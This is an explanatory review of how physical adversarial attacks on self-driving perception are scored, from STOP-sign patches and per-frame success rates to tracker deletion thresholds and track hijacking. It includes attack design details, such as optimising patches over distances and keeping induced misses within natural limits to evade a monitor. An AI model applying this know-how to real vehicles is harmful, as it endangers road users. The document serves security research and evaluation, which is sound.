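# Component-level and system-level metrics for attacks on autonomous driving perception

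## The driving stack and the two levels at which an attack can be scored

A self-driving car observes the road with cameras, and often with radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Neural networks turn the readings into a list of vehicles, pedestrians, signs and lane lines. An attacker can make the car misread the road by changing what its sensors pick up, for instance with a printed pattern on a STOP sign. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers, dates the first work on such attacks to 2017 and reports exponential growth from 2019 on.

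Researchers can score an attack on STOP-sign detection at the neural network, by counting the camera frames in which the network misses the sign, or at the car, by checking whether it drove over the stop line. An attack can succeed by the first measure and fail by the second. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested published STOP-sign attacks on a simulated car. The strongest attack hid the sign in 71% of frames, averaged over the approach, but the car never overran the line at speeds where it stopped reliably without an attack. The software between the detector and the brakes explains the difference.

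### One STOP sign through a modular stack

The driving stack is the software that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and braking. In a modular stack, separate programs do separate jobs and pass each other results that an engineer can read, such as a planned path or a box around a sign.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches a STOP sign at 25 mph with a camera that records 20 frames a second. If the car does not slow down, it travels about 56 cm between frames and records about seventy of them between 45 m and 4 m from the sign. The sign's width in each frame is s = fL/D, where L is its real width, D its distance from the camera and f the camera's focal length. The sign looks a third as wide at 45 m as at 15 m, and a detector may well miss it even without an attack. When Wang and colleagues filmed an untouched sign on a real road, the widely used detector YOLO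 v3 found it in every frame within 20 m, in 80% of frames between 20 and 25 m, and in none beyond 40 m.

The detector works on one frame at a time and outputs a box and a label for each object. The tracker then links boxes of the same object across successive frames. Wang and colleagues used a tracker built on a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts where an object will be in the next frame and corrects the prediction with the new detection. A tracker usually requires several detections before it adds an object and several misses before it drops one, so it keeps tracking a sign that the detector misses in a single frame.

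Many stacks also fuse sensors, combining the camera's output with that of lidar and radar. Fusion gives limited help with a STOP sign, because lidar and radar can detect a plate on a pole but the car reads the word mainly through the camera. A detailed map may help more. According to Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, the documentation of an open-source stack, a high-definition map contains traffic light positions, lane layouts and rights of way, which gives the car information about places its sensors cannot see yet. Fused systems can still be attacked. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 papers whose attacks changed what a vehicle did, and found that about as many targeted fused systems as single-sensor ones. Almost every attack on a fused system assumed that the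 attacker had full knowledge of the model.

Localization determines where the car is, and prediction estimates where other road users will go. Planning uses their outputs and the list of tracked objects to produce a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. If the STOP sign is on that list, the planned speed falls to zero before the line. Control turns the trajectory into pedal and steering commands. In the chain that Wang and colleagues ran, a PID controller handled speed, correcting it according to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

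*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) models the driving stack as a function A that turns the sensor input x at time t into steering, throttle and brake commands, y_t = A(x_t). These commands move the car, and the camera takes its next picture from a new place, so y_t affects x_{t+1}. A closed-loop test includes this feedback, whereas in an open-loop test the recorded input stays fixed whatever the software outputs.

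Sahu and colleagues stress that errors can cascade through this loop. The loop can also help the car. Braking for a tentatively detected sign reduces the distance the car travels between frames, so the detector gets more chances per metre to confirm the sign. If the detector misses the sign entirely, the car keeps its speed and covers the remaining distance in fewer frames. Neither effect appears in tests on a fixed recording.

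### Hiding attacks and appearing attacks

A hiding attack keeps the detector from reporting a real object or sign, while an appearing attack makes it report one that is not there.

Attackers most often use a printed patch, a pattern stuck on part of an object. A poster covers a larger surface, such as the whole face of a sign. Sensor interference disturbs the measurement without changing the scene, for example by aiming laser light at a camera or lidar, or by using sound to shake a camera's image stabilizer until the picture blurs. Shen and colleagues found that half of the attacks they reviewed changed the surface of objects. They suggest this is probably because such attacks carry over most directly from older research on manipulated digital images.

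The attacker's goal is an effect further down the stack. Shen and colleagues sort these goals into safety hazards, traffic-rule violations and loss of mobility. Loss of mobility includes a car blocking the street because it has stopped for a phantom obstacle or a light it keeps detecting as red. A hidden STOP sign leads to a rule violation if the car drives through, and to a collision only if something is crossing at that moment. A phantom obstacle may produce a hard stop or a stranded car. A detector's error rate does not distinguish between these outcomes.

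### Two levels of evaluation and the gaps between them

Shen and colleagues define component-level evaluation as measuring the attacked model alone, without the rest of the stack or closed-loop control. The metric depends on the component, such as detection rate for a detector, position error for localization, or steering error for a network that steers. They define system-level evaluation as measuring driving behaviour with the full stack running and the loop closed. The test can use a simulator or a real vehicle in which the software controls either the steering alone or the steering and pedals. Only about a quarter of the papers they surveyed included a system-level test.

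Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues make a similar distinction, but between attacks rather than experiments. A model-level attack exploits a weakness in a model to produce a model failure, such as a wrong label. A system-level attack manipulates the car's surroundings to cause a system-level failure, which they define as the system behaving in a way that deviates from its functional or safety requirements. This definition covers not only crashes but also cases where the car brakes for no reason or freezes.

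Shen and colleagues describe two "semantic gaps" between fooling a model and successfully attacking a car. The first is between the physical world and the model's input. An attacker on the pavement cannot set pixel values directly and has to use physical means, such as a sticker or a laser. They must then work out which sticker will produce the desired pixels from a moving car as distance and light change. An attack computed on image files may have no physical counterpart, so the survey excluded work that altered digital images without showing that the attack would be possible on a road.

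The other gap is between the model's error and the vehicle's behaviour. An error may not change how the vehicle drives. For example, the detector may miss an object that is still too far away for automatic emergency braking to react to, or the tracker may keep tracking the object through the frames in which the detector misses it. A printed patch filmed on a real road can close the first gap without closing this one, so a physical demonstration that stops at the detector's output is still a component-level evaluation.

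The second gap also exists without an attacker. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues cite safety engineering work that found no link between the safety requirements for a whole vehicle and the performance guarantees for its perception. For example, a vehicle might be required to stop before the line, while its detector is guaranteed to find 99% of signs in a test set. The 99% figure doesn't show whether the misses fall on scattered frames or on the frames the vehicle needs in order to stop in time.

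Component-level evaluation still has practical advantages. It needs no car or simulator, and Shen and colleagues put the price of a suitable research vehicle at about $250,000. It also shows which model failed, which a collision alone does not. Critics in the literature object to treating its result as a measure of danger.

### What a system-level test has to specify

Running "the whole system" still leaves a great deal open, because cars differ and so do roads. Wang and colleagues argue that a system-level result only means something relative to a system model, and they give this model three parts:

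- The software stack around the attacked component, including the closed loop. For an attack on a sign detector this means tracking, planning and control.
- The physical properties of the vehicle (the "plant", in control engineering). These include how hard it can accelerate and brake, how fast it can steer and where its sensors sit. For a STOP sign the main quantity is the minimum braking distance, within which the car can no longer stop before the line. The length of the hood and the position of the camera also matter, since they determine when the line drops out of the picture.
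- The driving scenario with the attacker's goal: the speed limit, the width of the lane, where the sign stands and which way it faces, how the car drives before it first sees the sign, and what counts as success. For the STOP sign, success means that the car passes the line.

The list affects how researchers film their signs. Wang and colleagues observe that earlier studies moved the camera straight towards the sign and turned the sign to imitate other viewing angles. Cars don't approach a STOP sign this way, because the sign stands beside the lane. Wang and colleagues therefore filmed along the lane, from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured the detection rate in each of nine stretches of the approach.

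They then fed these rates into a simulator. Whenever the simulated car came within range of the sign, the software kept or dropped the detection at random, with the probability measured for that distance. The tracker, planner and controller ran on the detections that remained. The component-level measurement is therefore an input to the system-level one, and the loop is closed because the car's driving determines which rate applies next. The random draw is a simplification, since misses on a real road may come in runs when glare or an awkward angle lasts for several frames. A tracker reacts differently to ten misses in a row than to ten scattered ones.

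One of their cases illustrates all three parts. At 30 mph the braking distance was about 15 m. An attack on YOLO v3 lowered the detection rate between 15 and 20 m only from 100% to 90.4%, so the tracker was still tracking the sign when the car had to start braking. With a faster car, weaker brakes or a tracker that dropped undetected objects sooner, the same patch might have scored differently. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites this finding as a reason to test attacks in closed loop on physical hardware.

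### Apollo, Autoware, openpilot and end-to-end models

Three open-source projects are common in these experiments. Apollo, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, covers the full driving stack from perception to control. Autoware, hosted by the Autoware Foundation, also covers the full stack. Its *Architecture design* lists the components as sensing, map, localization, perception, planning, control and an interface to the vehicle. Openpilot is driver-assistance software that owners can add to more than 275 supported cars. It is a Level 2 system on the Society of Automotive Engineers' six-level scale, meaning that it steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver must watch and be ready to take over.

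Studies that name one of these projects rarely test all of it. Wang and colleagues combined a lane-following planner from Apollo, the type of speed controller that openpilot uses, and a separate general-purpose tracker. Their result applies to that combination, not to Apollo or openpilot as shipped. The version tested also matters, since older attack studies used Autoware.AI. According to the Autoware Foundation's *Autoware.Auto* documentation, its successor has a different system architecture. The project has since reached version 2.0.

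All of the above assumes separate modules. An end-to-end model is a neural network that maps sensor data directly to a trajectory or control commands, and its developers train perception and planning together. Such designs are no longer used only for demonstration, as Shen and colleagues described them in 2022. Autoware still launches its rule-based modular stack by default, but version 2.0.0 offers a learned planner as an alternative, and the project plans to move to a single driving network checked by separate safety modules. Seven of the 21 papers reviewed by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues attacked end-to-end models.

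A fully end-to-end network has no module that outputs a detection such as "STOP sign, 18 metres", so there are no detections to score frame by frame. Autoware describes networks that represent the scene only as internal features, without explicitly detecting traffic lights or lanes, and names debugging and validation as open problems for that reason. An experimenter can still compare the steering output on a fixed recording with and without the attack, which is a kind of component-level test, but measuring the effect on a trip requires letting the model drive. Sahu and colleagues did this with two end-to-end models in a simulator, disturbing only the camera images and leaving lidar, radar and the other sensors untouched.

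In a modular stack, researchers can follow an error from one module to the next and see where it stops, but few have done so. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, whose database search ended in January 2024, found a lack of work on why some attacks fool a model but leave the vehicle unaffected. They also noticed that in many of the attacks that did affect a vehicle, the experimenters had not aimed for a particular failure but had caused some error in the model and then watched what the car did. Such an experiment can show that a crash is possible, but not, in general, when a wrong detection leads to a wrong manoeuvre.

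## Per-frame success rates and what their averages hide

Most papers on attacks against detectors report a per-frame attack success rate, the share of camera frames in which the detector gives the wrong output the attacker wants. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) explain what an attack must do to hide a STOP sign from the detector YOLO v2 in one frame. The detector proposes 1,805 boxes, five for each cell of a 19 × 19 grid. It discards a box if the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by the probability of the likeliest label, is below a threshold. The attack succeeds only if no box labelled as a STOP sign remains. The default threshold is 25%, but Eykholt and colleagues set it to 10%, which makes a sign harder to hide. Two teams can therefore report different rates for the same video if they use different thresholds.

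Researchers then have to combine the per-frame results into one number. According to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), earlier work on traffic signs either averaged over one or more distance ranges or scored a certain number of consecutive frames. To average over distance, researchers divide the vehicle's approach to the sign into bins, often 5 m long, measure the success rate in each bin and take the mean. To score consecutive frames, they can slide a window of n frames along the video and report the highest success rate in any window.

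Some studies instead score an attack by the drop in the detector's average precision between clean and attacked images. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, and average precision is the mean precision across all levels of recall. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box closely enough. The usual test divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and requires a result of at least 0.5. The drop in average precision reflects false alarms as well as misses, but it pools the images without regard to their order. It also counts a badly placed box as an error even if a car would have stopped for it.

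All of these scores need the same measurement on an unaltered sign, because detectors miss signs without any attack.

### The 2017 dispute

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that physical attacks posed little danger to self-driving cars. They used three published methods to alter photographs of STOP signs so that YOLO missed nearly all of them. They then printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, equivalent to a few metres from a full-sized sign. With the method that worked best at 0.5 m, YOLO detected 29% of the altered signs and 65% of the unaltered ones at that distance. At 1.5 m it detected 27% and 28%. Counting only misses would give the attack a success rate of 71% at 0.5 m and 73% at 1.5 m, even though it had almost no effect at 1.5 m.

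Lu and colleagues also attached printed signs to a real STOP sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, recording two frames a second. YOLO misclassified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the others. They concluded that a car could correct such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames. This was a claim about the whole car, but they tested only the detector, without a vote or a controller. Their result showed that patterns computed for a single image fail when the distance changes, but they left open whether someone could design a pattern that works across many distances.

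Another group, including Evtimov and Eykholt, soon presented altered STOP signs that fooled neural networks from many distances and angles. The Illinois researchers replied in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the other group's own images and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

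Lu and colleagues attributed the difference to the type of network attacked. Evtimov's group had cropped the sign out of each image, resized it to 32 × 32 pixels and passed it to a classifier, which only has to label what it is given. Cropping and resizing remove most of the changes in size and angle that occur as a car approaches. A detector has to find the sign first, and it rarely places the box exactly, so the pattern is shifted and rescaled by the time it reaches the labelling step. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

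By December 2017 three of the four, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, had made such patterns themselves. Their *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, but needed large alterations. In April 2018 *ShapeShifter* attacked Faster R-CNN with posters that covered the face of the sign. Chen and colleagues expected people to notice the conspicuous alterations but still read the sign correctly. In July Eykholt and colleagues extended RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations), a method they had first used against classifiers, to detectors. Outdoors, their poster hid the sign from YOLO v2 in 72.5% of frames and their stickers did so in 63.5%. Indoors, both reached about 85%. The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN, for which they had not designed it, in 85.9% of indoor frames but only 40.2% of outdoor ones.

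Shen and colleagues cite the July 2017 claim as an early belief that later work overturned. It was overturned for the detector, since some patterns do work at more than one distance. But the 2018 experiments did not test whether a car would use its correct frames to overrule the wrong ones. Eykholt and colleagues worked at distances of up to 30 feet (about 9 m), which a car at 25 mph covers in less than a second, and left moving vehicles to future work.

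*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raised a different objection. Signs blow over, some junctions lack signs they should have, and detectors miss some signs, so designers must build cars that can handle a missed sign. An attacker could also put a bag over the sign, which takes much less effort than an adversarial attack. The argument shows what a safe car would have to do, but not that existing cars do it. A car that copes with rare, random misses might still fail at a junction where an attacker has hidden the sign from every passing car.

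### Reported rates and attempts to repeat them

Two later STOP-sign attacks, SIB and FTE, recur in the literature alongside RP2. Their names abbreviate the titles of the papers that introduced them. None of the three papers came with source code, so Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the descriptions and consulted the original authors. They kept each paper's detector and distances:

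| Attack | Year | Detector | Success rate in the original paper | Success rate when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (stickers) | 2018 | YOLO v2 | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| SIB | 2019 | YOLO v3 | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| FTE | 2022 | YOLO v5 | 98.8% | 98.7% |

They attribute the differences mainly to the settings and real-world images used to generate the patterns. Two of the three rates agree closely. However, the ranking changed when they measured all three outdoors, each against the detector in the table, and averaged over six bins out to 30 m. SIB scored 87.1%, RP2 56.8% and FTE 47.5%. FTE hid the sign in 89% of frames within 5 m and in 75% between 25 and 30 m, but in only 3% between 15 and 20 m.

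Success rates also depend on which version of a detector is tested. Wang and colleagues tested a SIB sign designed for Faster R-CNN, printed from its authors' image, on a public toolbox's version of that detector. The attack succeeded in about 47% of frames between 40 and 45 m and in none at closer range, an average of 5.2%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the toolbox's version was trained differently from the one the attack was designed for.

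Attackers usually cannot obtain the detector inside a production car, so papers also report transfer rates, which are measured on detectors other than the one used to compute the pattern. The original papers reported rates of 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE. FTE's large lead disappeared when Wang, Xie and colleagues tested all three attacks on the same six other detectors over the same distances, measuring averages of 42.6% for RP2, 38.9% for SIB and 35.7% for FTE.

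### How many frames fall at each size

An average also depends on how often each view of the sign occurs in the test. Wang and colleagues derived how often each view occurs on a real approach, using the formula for the sign's width in the image, s = fL/D. Suppose that the car drives at a constant speed v and the camera records η frames a second. The car travels v/η metres between frames, so equal stretches of road give equal numbers of frames. If the approach starts at distance D₀, the number of frames recorded by the time the car is at distance D is

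F = (D₀ − D) · η/v = (D₀ − fL/s) · η/v.

Differentiating with respect to s gives the number of frames per unit of apparent size:

dF/ds = ηfL / (v·s²).

The number of frames therefore falls with the square of the size: when the sign looks twice as wide, a quarter as many frames fall within a pixel of that width. The roughly 73 frames of the 25 mph approach divide as follows, with the sign's width at 45 m as the unit:

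| Width of the sign | Distance | Frames | Share of frames | Share if all sizes were equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 45 to 22.5 m | 40 | 55% | 10% |
| 2 to 4 | 22.5 to 11.25 m | 20 | 27% | 20% |
| 4 to 11.25 | 11.25 to 4 m | 13 | 18% | 71% |

Wang and colleagues checked the formula against 30 simulated approaches at 25 mph and found a similar distribution. They also ran FTE's procedure 30,000 times to choose sign sizes, and it produced all sizes about equally often. An attacker who samples sizes this way optimises the pattern mainly for close views, which make up a small part of the approach. The same bias would affect a test set with equal numbers of images at each size.

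The formula assumes constant speed, so it underestimates the share of close views for a car that brakes on detecting the sign.

### Equal averages, different approaches

Even a correctly weighted average ignores the order of the frames. For example, if a car approaches a sign from 45 m to 4 m over 72 frames, two hypothetical attacks that each hide the sign in 36 frames would both score 50%. The alternating attack hides it in every other frame, so the detector never loses it for more than a twentieth of a second. The late attack hides it in the last 36 frames, so the detector misses it for 1.8 seconds, from about 24 m onwards. A tracker that can bridge a few missed frames would keep the sign throughout the alternating attack but might drop it during the late one.

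The best success rate over ten consecutive frames distinguishes the two attacks, at 50% for the alternating attack and 100% for the late one, but it does not show when the detector misses the sign. If the late attack is reversed, so that it hides the sign in the first 36 frames instead of the last 36, the average is still 50% and the best ten-frame rate is still 100%, although the detector now finds the sign in every frame from about 24 m onwards.

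The measurements of RP2 by Wang and colleagues show the effect on real data. Its 71% average covered nine bins between 4 and 45 m. They also measured how often YOLO v2 found an untouched sign in each bin, and the same calculation can be applied to those rates:

| Bins included | Altered sign missed | Untouched sign missed | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 20 m | 35% | 24% | 11 |
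| 4 to 30 m | 57% | 50% | 7 |
| 4 to 45 m | 71% | 66% | 5 |

YOLO v2 detected almost no signs beyond 20 m, altered or not, so each of the five farthest bins added a failure rate of about 100% to both columns. Between 10 and 20 m, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the untouched one. The stickers reduced detection only within 10 m. Extending the average from 20 m to 45 m doubled the attack's score but halved the gap between it and the untouched sign's score.

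The car's behaviour can also change a lot when the average success rate changes little. Wang and colleagues recomputed the RP2 pattern with sign sizes drawn according to the 1/s² rule. The average rose only from 71.2% to 74.2%, but the rate between 10 and 15 m rose from 24% to 51%, and between 15 and 20 m from 65% to 99%. At 25 mph, the simulated car had always stopped for the sign with the original pattern, but it overran the stop line in nine of ten runs with the new one.

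### How many studies test more than the component

Shen and colleagues reviewed how researchers had evaluated attacks and defences up to early 2022. Of 63 entries in their tables, which list some papers more than once, 90.5% included a component-level evaluation and 25.4% (16 entries) a system-level one. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, the system-level share was 7.4%. They compared these figures with surveys of two related fields, where researchers had evaluated 100% of attacks on drones and 94% of attacks on speech and speaker recognition at the system level. The gap is probably partly because a complete drone or voice assistant is far cheaper to buy and test than a self-driving car.

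Later reviews counted different things. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues narrowed 9,748 search results to 21 papers, but that is not a comparable share. Their search terms also covered boats, drones and spacecraft, and they excluded papers that ran an attack on a vehicle without reporting a system-level failure. Wang, Xie and colleagues reviewed a narrower group of six papers from 2017 to 2024 on attacks that hid or faked traffic signs with physical patches or posters. Two of the six tested a commercial vehicle, each using a single model.

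### What component scores are good for

Defenders of component scores usually say they are cheap, repeatable, independent of any particular driving stack, and useful for locating faults. The claim about cost holds. Wang and colleagues measured detection rates with printed signs and a phone camera, using at least 400 frames for each rate.

Success rates are repeatable only under fixed conditions. When retested with the same detector and distances, RP2 and FTE gave nearly the same rates, but SIB's was 24 points higher. Changing the distance range halved FTE's score. A percentage is hard to reproduce or compare without the detector's version, the confidence threshold, the distances and the result for an unaltered sign.

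Component scores do not depend on the tracker, the planner or the brakes, so one measurement can serve many stacks, which makes the scores useful for comparing detectors. Papers that infer danger to traffic from an average score are still open to criticism, and a low average can mislead as much as a high one. For example, an appearing attack may need to succeed only briefly if the car remembers every sign it detects.

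Component scores can still help locate a fault, despite the criticism of them. If a car overruns the stop line, the detector may have missed the sign, the tracker may have dropped it, or the controller may have braked too late. Detection rates for each stretch of the approach help to tell these cases apart. Wang, Xie and colleagues call the older averages potentially "highly misleading" about whole systems, but say explicitly that they do not deny the value of model-level metrics. Their own estimates of system-level success start from separate per-frame rates for each stretch.

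## Object tracking: how many consecutive misses it takes to lose an object

The planner in a modular stack brakes for tracks, not single detections. A track is the tracker's running estimate of one object's position and motion, and it can persist after the detector stops detecting the object. To hide a STOP sign from the car, an attacker therefore has to either prevent the tracker from creating a track or make the detector miss the sign for long enough that the tracker deletes the track.

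### The tracking cycle

Most trackers in driving stacks repeat one cycle for every camera frame. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, describe it for SORT, a simple tracker whose design many later ones share:

1. The tracker predicts where each object will appear next. For each track it stores the centre of the object's box in the image, the box's size and shape, and how fast the centre and size are changing. The Kalman filter assumes that these speeds stay constant. If the centre was at pixel 600 and moving right at 4 pixels a frame, the prediction is 604.
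2. It matches the predicted boxes with the boxes that the detector has just reported, usually by how much they overlap. An algorithm picks the set of pairs with the best total match. Some trackers also compare the objects' appearance.
3. It corrects each matched track. In one dimension, the new position is the predicted position plus K times the difference between the detected and predicted positions, where K lies between 0 and 1. If the detector reports pixel 610 and K is 0.5, the new position is 607. The filter also raises its estimate of the object's speed.
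4. It creates a track for an object that the detector has reported in H consecutive frames, and deletes a track that has had no match for R consecutive frames.

If the detector misses a tracked object, the tracker has no detection to correct its prediction, so it keeps moving the track at its last estimated speed, and the planner still receives the object. One successful match resets the miss count to zero.

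Trackers differ in their details, but *SlowPerception* (2024), a study of attacks that slow perception down, found that mainstream trackers use similar parameters. It also describes two thresholds for creating a track. The tracker starts a track internally after a few detections but passes it on only after more.

Wang and colleagues, in their 2023 study of STOP-sign attacks, took three pairs of settings from existing software and research. At 20 frames a second and 25 mph they work out as follows:

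| Source of the settings | H | R | Time to create a track | Time to delete a track | Distance driven before deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 4 | 6 | 0.20 s | 0.30 s | 3.4 m |
| Autoware.AI | 3 | 5 | 0.15 s | 0.25 s | 2.8 m |
| Research tracker | 4 | 40 | 0.20 s | 2.00 s | 22 m |

The large R follows a rule from earlier tracking research, which Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) cite in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*. The rule sets H to a fifth of the frame rate and R to twice the frame rate, which gives exactly (4, 40) at 20 frames a second and (6, 60) at 30. Jia and colleagues note that deployed stacks usually use smaller values. A small R removes false tracks quickly but also loses real objects sooner.

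Losing the track does not cause a crash at once. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a car approaching a stopped vehicle, with a tracker that drops an object after nine consecutive misses. By its calculation, five more misses lead to a collision. In that scenario, the car can avoid a collision after at most thirteen consecutive misses, whatever the detector's average performance.

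### How long a run of R misses takes

Suppose that the detector misses the sign in each frame with probability p, independently of all other frames. Let E(k) be the average number of frames until k misses have occurred in a row. To get there, the detector must first produce k − 1 misses in a row, which takes E(k − 1) frames on average. One more frame follows. With probability p it completes the run, and with probability 1 − p the count starts again from zero. Hence

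E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + (1 − p) · E(k), or E(k) = (E(k − 1) + 1)/p.

Starting from E(0) = 0 and applying this R times gives

E(R) = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p^R = (p^−R − 1)/(1 − p).

The table gives the result for the three values of R, again at 20 frames a second:

| Chance of a miss in each frame | R = 5 | R = 6 | R = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 frames (1.5 s) | 51 frames (2.6 s) | 1.9 billion frames (3 years) |
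| 90% | 7 frames (0.35 s) | 9 frames (0.44 s) | 667 frames (33 s) |
| 98% | 5 frames (0.27 s) | 6 frames (0.32 s) | 62 frames (3.1 s) |

With Apollo's R of 6, an attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames deletes the track almost immediately. At R = 40, the same attack would need about nine full approaches of 73 frames each to delete it once. These figures are averages, and the time to deletion varies widely. At R = 6, an attack that hides the sign in 60% of frames has a 29% chance of causing six consecutive misses within the first 20 frames.

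This calculation assumes that the tracker already has a track for the sign. If the sign is already altered when it comes into view, the tracker first has to create a track, and the same formula applies with H in place of R and the detection rate in place of the miss rate. At a miss rate of 60%, the detector finds the sign in 40% of frames, and four detections in a row take 63 frames on average, which is most of the approach. Requiring H detections in a row protects the car from false objects, but here it helps the attacker, because scattered detections of a real sign may never produce a track.

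### Why misses come in runs

Real misses are not independent. The sign has almost the same size, angle and lighting in successive frames, so whatever made the detector miss it in one frame is probably still there in the next.

The longest runs of consecutive misses occur when the sign is far away. Wang and colleagues measured the FTE attack against YOLO v3 and found an average miss rate of 53.3% over the approach, with almost all the misses at the far end. The detector missed the sign in 99.4% to 100% of frames between 25 and 45 m, and in none between 5 and 15 m. At 25 mph, the far stretch alone produces about 36 misses, nearly always consecutive. If the 53.3% rate applied independently to every frame, a run of 36 would take about 15 billion frames on average to occur. The run helped the attacker little because the tracker had not yet started tracking the sign.

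A simple model shows how much it matters when misses cluster in shorter runs within a stretch of road, such as those from glare. If the average miss rate stays at 60%, but the chance of a miss is 90% after a miss and 15% after a detection, the average wait for six misses in a row falls from 51 frames to 18. The wait for 40 in a row falls from three years to about 50 seconds. Clustering matters most when R, the number of consecutive misses it takes to lose an object, is large compared with the runs that chance alone would produce. At a miss rate of 90% and R = 6, moderate clustering barely changes the wait.

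*ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) measured natural runs of misses by counting the consecutive frames in which YOLO v3 failed to detect a pedestrian or vehicle. The run lengths followed an exponential distribution, in which a run is about equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has lasted. Both independent misses and the model above would produce this shape. Comparing the chance that a miss follows a miss with the overall miss rate would distinguish them. To make its attack inconspicuous, the study kept the runs the attack caused within the 99th percentile of natural ones. A monitor that checks only for unusually long gaps would have trouble detecting such an attack.

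The 2023 simulation by Wang and colleagues left out runs of misses within a stretch, so it may underestimate how often the tracker loses the sign, especially at R = 40. How often the car overran the line changed with the tracker settings, though the brakes also affected it.

### The 98% threshold

In a 2020 ICLR paper, Jia and colleagues were the first to analyse attacks on detection and tracking together. They argued that an attack on the detector alone must fool it in at least 60 consecutive frames to remove an object from a tracker with R = 60. They equated this with a success rate of over 98.3% (59/60) and observed that no published attack came close to it.

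The requirement of 60 consecutive frames is right for that tracker, but the 98% success rate is a poor substitute for it. An attack that fails in every sixtieth frame succeeds 98.3% of the time and never deletes the track, while an attack that succeeds 50% of the time would delete it if 60 of its successes came in a row. The percentage also depends on R, and the same reasoning gives 83% (5/6) for Apollo's settings and 80% for Autoware.AI's. Several later papers wrongly repeat the 98% figure as a general property of tracking.

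Jia and colleagues also tested a detection-only attack with shorter runs. It succeeded in up to about 25% of cases before reaching R frames. If the car's heading changed while the object was hidden, the track drifted from the object's true position, and the tracker could no longer match the returning detections to it.

### Hijacking a track in three frames

The same study found that an attack designed around the tracker needs far fewer frames. The attack shifts the detected box slightly to one side of the object. The shifted box still overlaps the tracker's prediction enough to match, so the correction step gives the track a false sideways speed. When the attack stops, the detector locates the object correctly again, but the track has moved too far away to match it.

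The false track then persists for up to R frames, and the tracker does not output the real object until the detector has reported it H times. With the recommended settings at 30 frames a second, a parked car could appear to drive into the lane for two seconds, or a car ahead could disappear for a fifth of a second. A larger R makes an object harder to hide but lets a false track last longer.

Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 clips they picked by hand from 100 random ones in the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset. The attack was meant to make parked cars appear to move into the lane in ten clips, and cars ahead appear to move out of the lane in the other ten. An attempt counted as successful if the tracker could not match the object's box to any existing track when the attack ended. This took two to three frames on average, and with three frames the success rate was nearly 100%. A single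 frame was enough in 50% or 30% of cases, depending on how much weight the filter gave to new detections.

A per-frame success rate can understate or overstate the danger of an attack. An attack that succeeds in only three frames of a 73-frame approach would have a rate of 4% and look harmless. An attack that succeeds in 90% of frames would look severe, but it may never remove the sign from a tracker with R = 40.

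The experiment was entirely digital, however, and had no planner or brakes. In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that Jia and colleagues set the false boxes by hand instead of producing them through the detector. When the ControlLoc team rebuilt the patch method from the 2020 paper's appendix, it succeeded in 20.69% of digital trials and in none with a real vehicle. The three-frame result thus describes how a tracker reacts to a misplaced box, but the study did not establish whether an attacker could misplace one on the road.

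### Later attacks on tracking

Ma and colleagues then built an attack that could. They report a 98.1% success rate on recorded driving scenes, averaged over four detectors and four trackers, and 79% in tests with a real vehicle. In their 2024 preprint, a successful attack took 2.8 frames on average, close to the 2020 figure. Apollo's tracker was the hardest to hijack, at 3.2 frames. They used printed patches in the preprint's outdoor tests, but in the 2025 version they use a monitor and state that static patches cannot meet the attack's requirements.

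Ma and colleagues also measured how the car behaved, which most work on tracking does not do. They ran Apollo in the LGSVL simulator and report collisions in 72.5% of runs where the attack shifted a real obstacle's perceived position out of the lane, and unnecessary emergency stops in 96.3% of runs where it shifted a parked car's perceived position into the lane. The rates in the preprint are slightly lower. Each condition there had 20 runs at 20 or 40 km/h, and neither failure occurred in benign runs.

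According to the preprint, the experimenters fed Apollo the positions of hijacked tracks from their outdoor tests. In the dimmer of two lighting conditions, the patch had succeeded in 70% of outdoor videos, yet the simulated car stopped unnecessarily in every run at 20 km/h. The simulated runs therefore seem to start from a successful hijack. If so, the collision rate per attempt is lower than the headline figure. For moving an obstacle out of the lane, multiplying the preprint's rates of 75% outdoors and 71.3% in simulation would give about 53%.

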